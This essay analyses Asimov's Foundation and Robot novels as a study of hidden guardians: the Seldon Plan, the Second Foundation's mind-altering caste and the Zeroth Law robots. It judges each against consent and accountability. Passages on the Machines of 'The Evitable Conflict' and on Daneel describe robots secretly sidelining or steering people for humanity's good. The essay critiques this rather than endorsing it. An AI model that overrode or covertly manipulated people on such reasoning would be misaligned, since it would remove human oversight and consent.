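# Hidden Guardians in Asimov's Foundation Series: The Second Foundation, the Zeroth Law and the Drift into Tyranny

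## The novels and the controllers they introduce

The *Foundation* series is a sequence of science fiction stories and novels by the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) about the fall of a Galactic Empire and a secret effort to shorten the dark age that follows. Asimov wrote it in two stretches, one in the 1940s and one from 1981 until his death. In the second, he joined it to his famous stories about robots whose built-in laws forbid them to harm people. Throughout the combined series, he explores how anyone could look after humanity for thousands of years, when governments decay and nobody lives long enough to see the result. He tried several solutions, and in each, some kind of controller works behind the scenes while most of the people under it do not know what it is doing.

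### Two series that became one

Asimov recalls in *The Foundation Trilogy* that the first series began on 1 August 1941, when he was 21 and on his way to see John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, without a plot for the story he had promised. He opened a book of Gilbert and Sullivan plays at random, saw a picture of a soldier, and free-associated from soldiers to the Roman Empire to a galactic empire. He and Campbell worked out the rest in an hour.

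The stories open on Trantor, the capital of an Empire of nearly twenty-five million inhabited planets. The mathematician Hari Seldon has calculated that the Empire will fall and that thirty thousand years of barbarism will follow. He cannot stop the fall, but he believes he can cut the barbarism to a thousand years. So he settles a colony of scientists, the First Foundation, on the remote planet Terminus, where it is meant to grow into a Second Galactic Empire. Eight stories appeared in *Astounding* between May 1942 and January 1950. A small publisher, Gnome Press, published them as three books between 1951 and 1953, with a new opening story that Asimov wrote last. The books cover little more than three hundred of the thousand years.

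The robot stories began slightly earlier, in 1940, and had nothing to do with Seldon. *I, Robot* (1950) collects the early ones. Two detective novels followed, *The Caves of Steel* (1954) and *The Naked Sun* (1957), in which a human policeman works with a humanlike robot named R. Daneel Olivaw. About thirty years later, Asimov made Daneel the most powerful figure in the Foundation series.

The *Isaac Asimov FAQ, Part 2/4* explains that Asimov conceived the two series as separate fictional universes and began to tie them together explicitly only in the 1980s. In the *Author's Note* to *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), he writes that he had no idea in 1942 that the series would ever merge, that he "did not plan consistency to begin with", and that he returned to Foundation under pressure from readers and publishers. Doubleday offered him a $50,000 advance, when he usually received about $3,000.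 Before starting, he reread the trilogy and was dismayed to find that it consisted of conversations. Asimov says he was reassured by the critic James Gunn's remark that the appeal lay in "the permutations and reversals of ideas", because he could supply those.

Given that history, the series may be less of a planned argument than it looks. Asimov did keep finding fault with his earlier controllers and putting new ones over them, but he also needed a surprise for each book, and overturning the last book's solution was a reliable way to get one.

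### The Laws and the science

Asimov stated the Three Laws of Robotics together for the first time in the story "Runaround", in March 1942, two months before the first Foundation story. They are:

1. A robot may not "injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. It must obey "orders given it by human beings", unless obeying would break the First Law.
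3. It must "protect its own existence", provided that this conflicts with neither the First Law nor the Second.

The Laws are strictly ranked. A robot must refuse an order to strike someone, because the First Law outranks the Second, and it must obey an order to walk into a furnace, because the Second outranks the Third. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, Asimov credited Campbell with formulating all three in a conversation in December 1940, while Campbell thought they were already implicit in the stories. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Asimov, Isaac* credits the Laws with helping to end the pulp-magazine image of the robot as a hostile metal monster and with giving Asimov loopholes to build plots on.

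Decades later Asimov added the Zeroth Law, which forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole or to let it come to harm by doing nothing. It outranks the other three laws, so a robot may harm a person or disobey an order when the good of humanity requires it.

The series also depends on psychohistory, Seldon's fictional mathematical science, which predicts the behaviour of very large populations but not of individuals. Its forecasts hold only if the population is large enough for statistics to apply and is unaware of the analysis.

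### Four controllers, in two different orders

These are the controllers in the order in which Asimov introduced them to readers:

- The Seldon Plan (1942) is the course of history that Seldon calculated to shorten the dark age to a thousand years.
- The Second Foundation (a mention in 1942, an active role from 1948) is a secret society of psychohistorians who keep the Plan on course by mentalics, the power to read and alter other people's emotions and thoughts.
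- Gaia (1982) is a planet whose inhabitants share one mind, and Galaxia is the proposed extension of that mind to the whole galaxy.
- The robots under the Zeroth Law (1985), Daneel above all, steer humanity in secret for thousands of years.

The Second Foundation has two dates because Asimov named it long before he gave it much of a role. In the first story, Seldon only mentions a "companion Foundation at the other end of the Galaxy" in a recorded speech. It became necessary after "The Mule" (1945), in which a mutant who can alter emotions conquers the First Foundation. Psychohistory cannot predict a single extraordinary person, so the story needed someone to repair the damage. Asimov then tried to finish the series by revealing where the Second Foundation was, but Campbell made him change the ending and write one more story.

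The table gives each book's publication date and its place in the fictional chronology. It leaves out three novels from 1950–52 about the Empire's earlier history, which introduce no controller.

| Published | Book | Place in the story | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | *I, Robot* | 1 | The Three Laws; the Machines, computers that run Earth's economy |
| 1951 | *Foundation* | 8 | The Seldon Plan |
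| 1952 | *Foundation and Empire* | 9 | The Mule, whom the Plan did not foresee |
| 1953 | *Second Foundation* | 10 | The Second Foundation at work |
| 1954, 1957 | *The Caves of Steel*, *The Naked Sun* | 2, 3 | Daneel, as a detective |
| 1982 | *Foundation's Edge* | 11 | Gaia, and the proposal for Galaxia |
| 1983 | *The Robots of Dawn* | 4 | Giskard, a robot with mental powers |
| 1985 | *Robots and Empire* | 5 | The Zeroth Law, by name |
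| 1986 | *Foundation and Earth* | 12 | Daneel as the hidden hand behind the rest |
| 1988, 1993 | *Prelude to Foundation*, *Forward the Foundation* | 6, 7 | Seldon's earlier life |

Asimov's own list in the *Author's Note* dates *Foundation and Earth* to 1983, which would put Daneel's return two years before the Zeroth Law. The *Isaac Asimov FAQ, Part 2/4* corrects the date to 1986. Three later novels, by Gregory Benford, Greg Bear and David Brin, continue the story with the approval of Asimov's estate, but they don't show what Asimov himself thought of his controllers.

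Gaia first appeared in print in 1982 and the Zeroth Law in 1985. The essay *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* correctly says that Gaia trumps the Second Foundation first, and then the robots do. Summaries often place the robots before Gaia, as Brin does in *Building on Isaac Asimov's Foundation*, a panel discussion by Bear, Benford and Brin (1997).

The order matters because a series that ended with Gaia would have replaced rulers with a shared mind that seems to need none. Instead, Asimov introduced Gaia first and revealed a robot behind it four years later. According to the blog post *Is Foundation a Utopian vision?*, readers learn in *Foundation and Earth* that Daneel had set in motion Gaia, the Foundations and Seldon's creation of psychohistory. In story order, then, the robots are at work long before the Plan, and the controllers readers met earlier turn out to be Daneel's projects.

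The claim about dates needs a qualification, because the idea behind the Zeroth Law is much older than its name. In "The Evitable Conflict" (June 1950), the Machines quietly sideline people who oppose them, doing slight harm to a few for the benefit of everyone. Shmoop's *I, Robot Morality and Ethics Quotes* reproduces robot expert Susan Calvin's explanation. Since the Machines work for all humanity, the First Law becomes for them "No Machine may harm humanity", with the same clause about inaction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction treats the Zeroth Law as "implied" in this story, which if anything understates its presence. But in 1950 the rule is Calvin's reading of the First Law, and it applies to stationary computers on Earth, in a story that had no connection with Foundation. The separate law, which ranks above the First and guides robots who shape the history of the galaxy, dates from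 the 1980s.

### Guardianship, paternalism and tyranny

All four controllers practise guardianship, which Käkelä (2017) describes in *The Cowboy Politics of an Enlightened Future* as "the constant management of the course of humankind" by enlightened heroes or other entities that take power over the masses. More generally, guardianship is the continuous management of a society, for its own good, by those who claim to know better than its members.

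It matters that this control is continuous. Käkelä likens Asimov's problem-solvers to the gunman of a western, who ignores procedure, saves the villagers and rides off. If the gunman stays on as an administrator, he uncomfortably resembles a tyrant. In *Managing and Manipulating History*, Käkelä argues that benevolent manipulation in these stories predetermines the future of everyone except the elite doing the manipulating, who keep the power to choose.

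Paternalism is narrower than guardianship. It means overriding or bypassing a person's choice on the ground that the person will be better off. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient distress commits a single paternalistic act. Guardianship is a permanent way of governing based on the same attitude.

Tyranny, as used here, is rule that its subjects cannot consent to, contest or end. It need not involve cruelty, as it does in everyday speech, because it depends on what the ruled are able to do and not on the ruler's motives. A regent who loves the people and governs them well for forty years is still a tyrant if nobody may refuse, criticise or dismiss the regent. The people's good fortune depends entirely on the regent, and they have no remedy if the regent then makes a bad mistake or leaves the post to somebody worse. Reger describes this combination of benevolence and tyranny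 in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* (2025), calling the two Foundations of *Foundation's Edge* "twin forms of enlightened despotism".

Asimov's controllers fit the definition for two reasons. They rule in secret, which is enough by itself, since people cannot consent to or campaign against a government they have never heard of. Mentalics can also produce false consent by adjusting people's feelings. Someone adjusted in this way may sincerely welcome the ruler, but that welcome does not authorise the ruler's power.

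A reader could fairly object that this makes every fully hidden guardian a tyrant by definition, whatever happens in the story. But the definition leaves open whether such tyranny could ever be justified, and the stakes Asimov chose make that possibility hard to dismiss. If Seldon is right, the Plan spares the galaxy twenty-nine thousand years of barbarism.

Four questions bring the definition down to cases:

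- Who authorised the controller?
- Who knows of it?
- Who can correct it?
- Who can end it?

Salvor Hardin, the mayor of Terminus in "The Mayors", is an ordinary politician who took power in a bloodless coup, and his ally Yohan Lee has had the opposition under surveillance for a month. Yet a young councilman, Sef Sermak, can walk into Hardin's office, denounce his foreign policy, demand his resignation and announce a new party to oust him. Lee thinks Sermak may well win the next election. Despite the coup, everyone on Terminus knows that Hardin governs them, opponents can attack his policy in public, and voters can remove him within a year.

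The answers are different for the neighbouring kingdoms, which Hardin supplies with nuclear power under cover of an invented religion, with priests who sincerely believe in it. The people of those kingdoms never agreed to the arrangement and do not know that it is a policy, so they cannot correct it or vote it out. The four questions therefore have to be asked separately for each group that a controller affects. Hardin is also controlled, because he works within limits that Seldon calculated before the colony existed. An election on Terminus can remove Hardin but not those limits.

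## The Seldon Plan: a prediction that must be kept secret

Hardin's voters cannot campaign against the limits Seldon set, because nobody on Terminus knows what they are. Seldon kept them secret deliberately. His method works only on people who do not know what it forecasts for them, so he could not have published the Plan and still expected it to work.

### From gas molecules to a galaxy

Looper's *What Is Psychohistory In Apple TV+'s Foundation?* quotes a remark by Asimov, who trained as a chemist, that he modelled psychohistory on the kinetic theory of gases. The remark comes from the posthumous collection *Gold* (1995). Nobody can follow a single molecule in a flask of air, but the flask holds so many that the fast and slow ones average out and the pressure on the glass stays steady. In Seldon's version, people are the molecules and the course of a civilisation is the pressure.

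The 1951 book sets out psychohistory's two conditions in an entry from a fictional encyclopedia. The population must be "sufficiently large for valid statistical treatment", and its ignorance of the analysis keeps its reactions "truly random". (In the 1980s Asimov added a third, which his characters had taken for granted: that humans are the only intelligent species involved.)

At his trial, Seldon puts the Empire's population at nearly a quintillion (10¹⁸), while Brin (2015), in *The Robots and Foundation Universe*, gives ten quadrillion (10¹⁶). The smaller figure makes more sense, because a quintillion people spread over twenty-five million planets would average forty billion per planet, which is the population of Trantor, a planet covered by one continuous city.

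Seldon calculates a 92.5 per cent probability that Trantor will lie in ruins within three centuries. He blames a growing bureaucracy, failing initiative, rigid castes and stifled curiosity. He tells the court that these trends have run for centuries and have enormous inertia, so changing them would take either a comparably enormous number of people or a small group working for a very long time. His hundred thousand followers are too few to save Trantor, even if they and their descendants work for three hundred years. But they can deflect events "just a little", which he thinks is enough to cut the dark age to a thousand years.

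### A crisis with one way out

The Foundation then has to stay on the shorter course for centuries, though nobody on Terminus knows what it is. Seldon's solution is known as a Seldon crisis, a moment when circumstances leave only the right action open. Hardin works out the rule for himself. In a speech Elkins quotes in *Isaac Asimov's FOUNDATION Novels*, he argues that the crisis has not come while the Foundation still has more than one option, and that until it comes the Foundation should let things drift.

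The first crisis comes fifty years after the settlers land. Terminus has almost no metal and lives by trade. Its last trade route runs through Anacreon, whose governor has just broken with the Empire and made himself king. An envoy from Anacreon offers to protect the planet against a rival kingdom in return for a military base and taxes in gold. When he learns that Terminus has no gold and mints its coins from steel, he asks for land for Anacreon's nobles instead. Terminus has no army, and the scholars of the Encyclopedia's Board of Trustees, who govern the planet, expect the Emperor to defend them.

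Hardin, still a mayor with hardly any authority, asks the envoy whether Anacreon could spare some plutonium for the power plant. The question startles the envoy, and Hardin concludes that Anacreon and its neighbours have lost nuclear power. A visiting chancellor of the Empire then promises nothing, and Anacreon sends an ultimatum.

By now Terminus cannot fight, pay or call for help. But it has the only nuclear technology in the region, and each of the four kingdoms dreads seeing another get it. Hardin takes power from the Board and lets Anacreon's troops land. Then he visits the other three kingdoms and explains what will happen to them if Anacreon keeps Terminus. They issue a joint ultimatum, and Anacreon withdraws. On the day of Hardin's coup, a vault on Terminus opens and plays a recording of Seldon, who has been dead for half a century. He tells the Board that it no longer has any freedom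 of action and that the solution is obvious, but he does not say what it is.

Seldon's claim that only one course remained has to be read charitably, since the Board would have gone on waiting for the Emperor and psychohistory cannot have predicted Hardin. He must mean the weaker claim that a planet in this position will produce somebody who sees the way out. Käkelä notices a similar tension in a later crisis, when the trader Hober Mallow defeats the hostile state of Korell by cutting off trade and waiting for its Foundation-made appliances to break down. Mallow insists that historic forces, not individuals, solve these crises, yet he schemes his way into office to make sure that those forces can take effect.

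### Large numbers and shared influences

In *Foundation and Empire*, Bayta says that the laws of history are as absolute as those of physics, and that any larger errors arise only because history deals with fewer humans than physics does atoms. She is right that numbers matter, but steady averages also depend on individuals varying independently, and people are much less independent than molecules.

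The following illustration does not come from Asimov. Suppose N people each choose how much of their income to save, and individuals typically differ from the average by σ, the standard deviation. If they all choose independently, the population's average typically varies by σ/√N. With N = 10¹⁶, that is 10⁻⁸ of σ, so if σ is 1,000 credits, the galactic average varies by a hundred-thousandth of a credit.

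If the choices of any two people instead have a correlation, ρ, of just 10⁻⁶, then roughly a millionth of the variance in each person's choice comes from something everybody shares. The formula becomes σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N), and the average strays by about 10⁻³ of σ, or one credit, which is 100,000 times more than before. Adding more people no longer helps. With Seldon's quintillion people in place of ten quadrillion, the average strays by 10⁻⁹ of σ if their choices are independent, but still by 10⁻³ of σ if they are correlated. The correlated average is about as accurate as the average of a million independent people.

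An error of a thousandth of σ is small enough for a forecaster to accept, but the correlation could be much higher than a millionth. If it is one in a hundred, the average strays by a tenth of σ, when Seldon was counting on a hundred-millionth. He can allow for the shared influences he knows about. When he shows his new recruit, the mathematician Gaal Dornick, the calculation for Trantor, he adds terms for assassinations, revolts by viceroys and economic depressions. But a shared influence that he has left out could still throw off the forecast.

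The Mule is an extreme case. He spreads despair through whole planets and turns enemy commanders into devoted followers, so world after world falls with little or no fighting. Among the people he reaches, this shared influence outweighs everything else and pushes them all in the same direction, so their reactions no longer cancel out in the average. Seldon had assumed that "human reaction to stimuli would remain constant" (quoted in Elkins), but the Mule changes the reaction itself. In the next recording played on Terminus, Seldon discusses a civil war that the Mule's attack has prevented. The Plan is then useless until the Second Foundation repairs it.

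A huge population may even make such an accident more likely. The sceptical essay *Psychohistory* points out that a quintillion people give a freak mutation many chances to occur. If one birth in a quadrillion produced a Mule, ten quadrillion people would include about ten.

In *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics*, Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, thinks the Plan would fail even without a mutant like the Mule. He argues that societies are chaotic in the technical sense, meaning that tiny differences in starting conditions grow until detailed long-range forecasts become worthless. Mathematicians worked out this kind of chaos decades after Asimov wrote the stories. In effect, Turchin writes, "we are all 'Mules'", though most of us have only a slight influence. He still thinks history has patterns. Individuals may delay or lower a coming peak of unrest, but some peak will come.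 On this view, Seldon could be right that the Empire will fall, but he could not set a vault to open fifty years later in the very week of a crisis on one small planet.

### Why the forecast has to stay secret

The population must be ignorant of the forecast for the same mathematical reason. A published forecast is a shared influence, because it gives everyone the same new information to act on. Suppose Seldon had announced that Anacreon would occupy Terminus and then be driven out by its three neighbours. Anacreon could have bought off the neighbours beforehand. Terminus might not have sent anyone to talk to them, because it expected their help anyway.

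The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Psychohistory* observes that the trilogy's plot depends on this condition. The condition also explains why the settlers include no trained psychologist. According to Hardin, Seldon could work only with "blind mobs" who did not foresee the results of their own actions, and anyone on Terminus who could do the calculation would have upset it.

Brin (2023), in *Isaac Asimov, Karl Marx & the Hari Seldon Paradox*, finds a historical parallel in Marx's prediction that an increasingly skilled working class would come to resent its employers and overthrow them. In Brin's view, Marx never imagined that hundreds of thousands of people would read the prediction and find it convincing enough to change course. In the United States, Franklin Roosevelt and his circle gave workers a share in a strong middle class, and the revolution did not come. Brin quotes a reader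 of his blog who uses the name "Seldon's Paradox" for the way an accurate prediction, once people know of it, sets off the forces that falsify it. The reader adds that when the revolution fails to arrive, the rich can stop worrying and let the reforms lapse, which makes the old prediction look plausible again.

This is a thin account of the New Deal. Brin's evidence about motives is a remark he attributes to the financier Joseph Kennedy, that he would rather lose half his wealth to taxes than all of it to revolution. Kennedy could have feared revolution without having read Marx. Marx's prediction also attracted people who set out to make it come true, and in Russia they took power. Publishing a forecast can therefore make it more likely to come true as well as less likely. Either effect would be a problem for Seldon, because his equations don't account for people reading them.

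Elkins reads the trilogy as a crude version of Marxism but sees a sharp difference between the two over secrecy. Seldon's theory fails if the masses learn it, whereas Marx expected the masses to adopt his theory as a guide to action, so spreading it was part of how it would succeed.

Turchin doubts that secrecy matters so much, because most people ignore what professors predict. He had forecast a peak of political violence around 2020, and he was fairly confident that American policymakers would not read the forecast and prevent the trouble. He would be delighted if they did, because he thinks the purpose of social science is to avoid bad outcomes. His first point does not apply to Terminus, where the whole government gathers to hear Seldon speak. His second point is stronger, but it applies to only one of Seldon's two forecasts. Seldon would be happy to see his forecast of thirty thousand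 years of barbarism disproved, but he wants the thousand-year course to come true, so disturbing it would be a real loss.

Seldon does not hide everything. Some of his results leak to the aristocracy before the trial, and he tells Dornick that he has taken the leak into account. The Foundation learns from the vault that "the path has been marked out" and that it leads to a new empire. Apparently people can safely know the Plan's outcome as long as they do not know the steps that lead to it.

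### What nobody could agree to

Because the Plan must be kept secret, nobody living under it can give informed consent to its particular steps, however willing they might have been. To agree to something, people need to know roughly what it is, and Seldon cannot tell the settlers beforehand what will happen to them, because telling them would change it. He does tell them afterwards, when they have nothing left to decide.

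Seldon could have asked for a weaker form of consent, like that of patients in a drug trial, who agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill and understand why the doctors won't tell them. He could have sought volunteers to go to the edge of the galaxy and face dangers that he could not describe. He didn't ask, because he thought too few would agree. He tells Dornick that twenty thousand families would perhaps not make that journey "of their own will".

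The rest of the Empire gets no say either. At the trial the prosecutor suggests that Trantor need not fall if a great many people decide to prevent it, and Seldon replies, "That is right." Shortly afterwards, though, he tells the judges that no conceivable effort can stop the fall. Persuading people would have been a huge task, since the decline affects the whole Empire, and he may well have been right to think it hopeless. But it would not have required deceiving anyone, and he never proposes trying it.

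### Does the Plan only predict?

A defender of Seldon could reply that consent doesn't matter, because a forecast doesn't force anybody to do anything. The story "Dead Hand" (1945) supports this. Bel Riose, a brilliant general of the dying Empire, attacks the Foundation, and an old patrician named Ducem Barr tells him to use his free will however he likes: "You will still lose." Riose does lose, without Seldon's followers coercing him, deceiving him or playing any other part in his defeat. The Emperor, frightened by Riose's victories, recalls him and has him executed. Any emperor strong enough to hold the throne would have done the same, and a weak one would have tempted Riose to seize the throne. Asimov found this sort of inevitability comforting. Looper quotes him recalling that, while Hitler kept winning, he could bear life only by convincing himself that Hitler was doomed whatever he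 did.

Seldon founds Terminus through deception. He visits Dornick on his first day on Trantor purely to provoke the authorities into making arrests. Dornick learns this in detention from a lawyer, who puts his chances of coming through at 77.2 per cent. The Chief Commissioner, Linge Chen, then offers Seldon exile or death, and Seldon pretends to hesitate before accepting the exile he has been preparing for two and a half years. He assures Chen that the encyclopedia will be his only activity. Fifty years later, in the vault recording, Seldon admits that the encyclopedia was a fraud. It had secured a charter from the Emperor, attracted the settlers and kept them busy until they could no longer turn back.

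The settlers therefore went to Terminus under threat of force from the Empire. Chen had said that he would otherwise execute Seldon and as many followers as necessary. Seldon had manoeuvred him into making this threat, which served Seldon's own purpose.

Seldon helps cause even the first crisis. Before he dies, he tells Dornick that his successors will "instigate the revolt on Anacreon at the right time", and that revolt cuts Terminus off and leaves it with a single option. Elkins complains that characters in the trilogy confuse what a scientist can determine in advance with what is already determined, and that Barr credits Seldon's laws with the power to "govern and predict" without explaining how they govern. In the opening story, at least, they govern because Seldon and his colleagues arrange events.

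So the defence holds for Riose but not for the people of Terminus. The only authority Seldon obtained from anyone outside his project was an imperial charter for a reference book. The settlers could not correct the Plan, because he had sent nobody with them who could check it. Nor could they object to him, because he was dead and spoke to them only through recordings.

### A thousand years of emergency

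Only the scale of the disaster could excuse this. Käkelä examines that excuse in his article comparing Asimov with Robert Heinlein, another leading writer for *Astounding*. In Heinlein's "The Man Who Sold the Moon", the businessman D. D. Harriman bribes and lies his way towards the first Moon flight. He insists on keeping personal control of the venture because it could lead to Armageddon in the wrong hands. Harriman remarks that nothing is "so permanent as a temporary emergency".

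Käkelä argues that Asimov and Heinlein both assume, without saying so, that danger is always too close for slow, democratic methods. An exceptional man who understands history therefore steps in and does what he must. His solution lasts until the next crisis, which calls for another such man. Since the crises never end, democracy is postponed indefinitely. Seldon, speaking from the vault, promises the Foundation "a series of crises" over centuries. Käkelä does see differences between the writers. Heinlein is more of a satirist, and Harriman's concern for mankind is often hard to distinguish from his interest in profit. Asimov's heroes more readily accept their own limits and step down.

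Ordinary politics on Terminus survives better than this account suggests. Hardin has to face his opponents in public, and Mallow wins the mayor's office in an election. But Käkelä's case about the Plan itself is, if anything, too mild. Rulers who claim emergency powers usually point to a danger that they did not create and that will pass. Seldon's crises follow a timetable, his own people help to start the first of them, and each has to be bad enough to leave the Foundation no choice. The series is due to last a thousand years, which is more than thirty generations by Seldon's own reckoning of thirty years to a generation.

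## The Second Foundation: a hidden caste that corrects the Plan

Seldon sent no psychologists to Terminus, but he left a group of them on Trantor to look after his equations for the thousand years of the Plan. They stayed there in secret after the Empire fell. In *Second Foundation* (1953), Asimov shows them at work in the fourth century of the Plan, some decades after the Mule's conquests. They had to reveal their existence to stop the Mule, and people on Terminus now know that somebody is watching over them.

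### How correction works

Unlike the Mule, who is a mutant, the members of the Second Foundation gain their powers by training. The First Speaker who defeats him explains that all humans have some capacity to sense one another's emotions directly, though it withered once they learned to talk. Second Foundationers recover this capacity. They hold whole conversations in small gestures, and they can alter a mind as well as read it. In the story's last instalment, which Astounding Science-Fiction (1950) printed three years before the book came out, a scientist on Terminus named Toran Darell proposes that every emotion changes the brain's faint electromagnetic fields. He suggests that a mind with a strong field could align a weaker one, much as a magnet aligns the atoms in a steel bar.

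Students grow up in seclusion, "where all knowledge is filtered to you", and the best become apprentices to the Speakers. A Speaker needs mathematical ability but must also love the Plan: "to him it must be life and breath".

A later First Speaker gives one of these apprentices, whom Asimov calls only the Student, his first lesson. He starts with the Prime Radiant, a plain black cube that projects the Plan onto two walls, each thirty feet long and ten high. Seldon's equations appear in black and everybody else's additions in red. The Student takes the Plan for a finished work of art. The First Speaker tells him sharply that it is "neither complete nor correct", and that more than a dozen generations have been improving it.

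To become a Speaker, the Student will have to make his own contribution to the Plan. Five boards will check his mathematics, and he will defend it against "a concerted and merciless attack". They will examine it again two years later, and if it survives, it will enter the Plan without his name.

The First Speaker's own addition to the Plan concerns a period nearly four centuries ahead, when rival leaders will be fighting over the young Second Empire. An even fight could tear it apart, and an uneven one could make it rigid. He also found a 12.64 per cent probability that the rivals would compromise. By his calculation, the compromise would first freeze the Empire and then lead to worse civil wars, so he worked out how to prevent it, and the Speakers intend to do so.

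*Forward and Backward with the Foundation* complains that the Second Foundation sees itself as a ruling class rather than a scientific community. The organisation does subject amendments to the Plan to demanding peer review, but all the reviewers are members, and the most senior of them rose through their love of the Plan. They are well placed to find mistakes in its equations, but not to ask whether anyone should be carrying it out.

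Members also compare the equations with what is happening in the galaxy. The Student's homework is to analyse the point at which the Mule pushed history onto a path with a probability of less than one per cent. He has to estimate how long the divergence can last before it becomes impossible to correct, where it would lead, and what might correct it. The First Speaker puts the Plan's current chance of success at 21.4 per cent.

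The Second Foundation alters the minds of a few chosen people to bring events back on course. Psychohistory is little help in this, because it has no meaning for groups smaller than a planet's population. The First Speaker admits that he is relying on low probabilities and dangerous assumptions. The Student calls the result a desperate guess, but the First Speaker prefers to call it "an intelligent guess".

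### What the Plan is for

Seldon told the court that he wanted to shorten the dark age. When the First Speaker asks what the Plan is for, the Student names a more ambitious goal, a civilisation "based on mental science". People have so far made progress mainly in handling the physical world, and have left control of themselves and their societies to chance and intuition. As a result, he says, no culture has ever been more than about 55 per cent stable.

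Such a civilisation has practically no chance of arising by itself. Many people can contribute to physical science, and everyone can see its benefits. The benefits of mental science are harder to see, and only a tiny minority can lead others in it. Their leadership would become "a benevolent dictatorship of the mentally best", whom the Student describes as "virtually a higher subdivision of Man". Everyone else would resent them, and they could stay in power only by using enough force to reduce the rest of humanity to the level of brutes, an outcome the Student calls repugnant.

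The Student's proposal keeps the same people in charge, though he may sound as if he is rejecting dictatorship. Under the Plan, he explains, humanity will in six hundred years be "ready for the leadership of Mental Science". By then the First Foundation will have united the galaxy politically, and the Second will supply "a ready-made ruling class". The First Speaker calls this answer "fairly adequate". The Plan removes the resentment that would make force necessary.

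People might come to accept such rulers for good reasons, after centuries of education and experience. But the future rulers are also preparing people to accept them, and they can do it by altering people's feelings. Neither the First Speaker nor the Student mentions any point at which humanity could refuse them.

The First Speaker then asks the Student why the Second Foundation has to hide. The Student repeats Seldon's reason for keeping the Plan secret, which the First Speaker calls incomplete. He says the Second Foundation must also hide its existence because people would resent and fight "a ruling class of psychologists". He adds that nobody makes this point in class, though students should be able to work it out.

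The two secrets have very different reasons behind them. Publishing the equations would spoil the forecast no matter who held them or what they wanted. The second secret exists because people would object to their future rulers if they knew about them.

The idea of a higher subdivision of humanity is also hard to reconcile with the earlier explanation that everyone has the mental sense in a weak form. The gift for leading others may be much rarer than the sense itself, but nobody can find out how rare while one small group controls all the training.

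### The search on Terminus

The second half of the book, "Search by the Foundation", begins with some citizens of Terminus who have drawn the conclusion the First Speaker fears. Five men meet at Darell's house. One of them, Pelleas Anthor, brings brain-wave records of officials, academics and businessmen. Each record has a flat stretch, called a "Tamper Plateau", where there should be strong swings. The plateau shows that someone has removed an emotion or attitude. Anthor's late teacher, Kleise, found it in almost one in a thousand of the influential people he studied.

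Another of the five, the broadcaster Jole Turbor, attacked the public's blind faith in the Second Foundation until the government took him off the air. Anthor blames this on a financier whose brain has the plateau. Darell once worked with Kleise on the same research but gave it up because he did not want to learn "that we were not our own masters".

The Student has worked out why the Second Foundation must stay secret. If people on Terminus believe that guardians will always rescue them, most will stop making an effort and a few will turn hostile. Some may also take up psychology, although the Plan requires them to concentrate on physical science. The Speakers therefore set out to convince the First Foundation that it has found and destroyed the Second.

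The conspirators send a librarian, Homir Munn, to search the Mule's old palace on the planet Kalgan. Darell's fourteen-year-old daughter Arcadia, who insists on being called Arkady, overhears the plan and stows away on Munn's ship. The mistress of Kalgan's ruler, Lord Stettin, is secretly a Second Foundation agent. She guides Munn's actions and gets Arkady away to Trantor. The Second Foundation also makes sure that Stettin declares war on the First Foundation, and he loses the war.

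When Munn returns, the others test him and find that someone has altered his mind. He weeps and protests, "I don't feel any different." In his case, at least, they have a brain-wave record to check his impression against.

Darell has also been working on a defence, a Mind Static device that produces random electromagnetic noise to hide people's minds from anyone trying to read them. By the end of the war it protects the mayor's offices, the legislature and most of the key factories. At high intensity it causes terrible pain, but only to people with the trained mental sense, just as a blinding light hurts only people who can see.

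Arkady has sent her father, Darell, the message "A circle has no end." He takes the circle to be the rim of the galaxy. Anyone who follows it from Terminus in search of the other end will arrive back at Terminus, so he concludes that the Second Foundation is there. He turns up the device in front of his friends, and Anthor falls to the floor screaming. Anthor confesses that he is a Second Foundationer and that Darell is right about the location. The First Foundation rounds up about fifty agents and believes it has won.

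The fifty gave themselves up deliberately. They knew they faced death or permanent imprisonment, and their colleagues could not strengthen their minds beforehand because the First Foundation might have detected it. Fifty was the smallest number that would be convincing, though the First Speaker would have preferred seventy-five to leave a margin for error.

"We are hidden once more, and safe – at the cost of fifty men," the Student says, leaving out the war. Anthor, while arguing that Kalgan had barely suffered, mentioned that the First Foundation had killed "a few thousands". The First Speaker discusses the war only as a matter of morale and timing. He reasons that Terminus both hated the Second Foundation and relied on it, so its apparent destruction before the war would have caused panic, and Stettin would have attacked anyway. After a great victory, people could bear the loss. He may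 be right about Stettin, but his own agents made sure the war happened when he needed it.

### How the guardians came to guard themselves

The Second Foundation had killed to keep its secret before. During the Mule's conquests, the psychologist Ebling Mis discovered its location while trying to warn it about the Mule. The First Speaker says that his predecessors made sure Mis "did not survive the discovery". They had a strong reason: the Mule was travelling with Mis in disguise and was about to hear the answer. At that time, a threat to the Second Foundation also threatened everyone the Mule wanted to rule.

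By Darell's time the Mule is long dead, and the Second Foundation is hiding from people who object to interference with their minds. The Speakers can still treat a citizen's wish to keep his thoughts to himself as a threat to civilisation. They reason that the galaxy depends on the Plan, the Plan depends on them, and they depend on secrecy, so whatever preserves the secret is good for the galaxy.

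The Speakers don't have to be selfish to think like this. The fifty volunteers clearly weren't, since they sacrificed themselves for the institution. But the Second Foundation also sacrificed soldiers who had never heard of its scheme, and nobody outside it could object.

The Second Foundation's secrecy also makes its opponents more ruthless. Once Darell thinks he has caught all the Second Foundationers, he considers sterilising them, exiling them to a planet saturated with Mind Static, or giving them "a quiet death". He cannot negotiate limits on what they do because he could never tell whether they were respecting those limits.

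### Arkady Darell's altered mind

Darell's victory worries him because it was so easy. He asks Arkady how she knew that the Second Foundation was on Terminus. She can't explain it, and he realises that her certainty might have come from intuition or from mental control. He decides to record her brain waves and promises that if they show tampering, the two of them will go back to Trantor and forget the rest of the galaxy. The recording is normal, and he laughs with relief.

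Darell's test detects Tamper Plateaus, which appear when someone removes an existing emotional bias but not when someone adds one. Most adults already have attitudes that a controller would have to remove first, but a newborn baby does not. The Second Foundation altered Arkady's mind soon after her birth on Trantor, so her father's test could not detect the change. The Second Foundation had also sent Anthor to teach him about Tamper Plateaus. The Student had calculated a thirty per cent chance that Darell would suspect Arkady, and the First Speaker had made sure that if he did, he would rely on a test she would pass.

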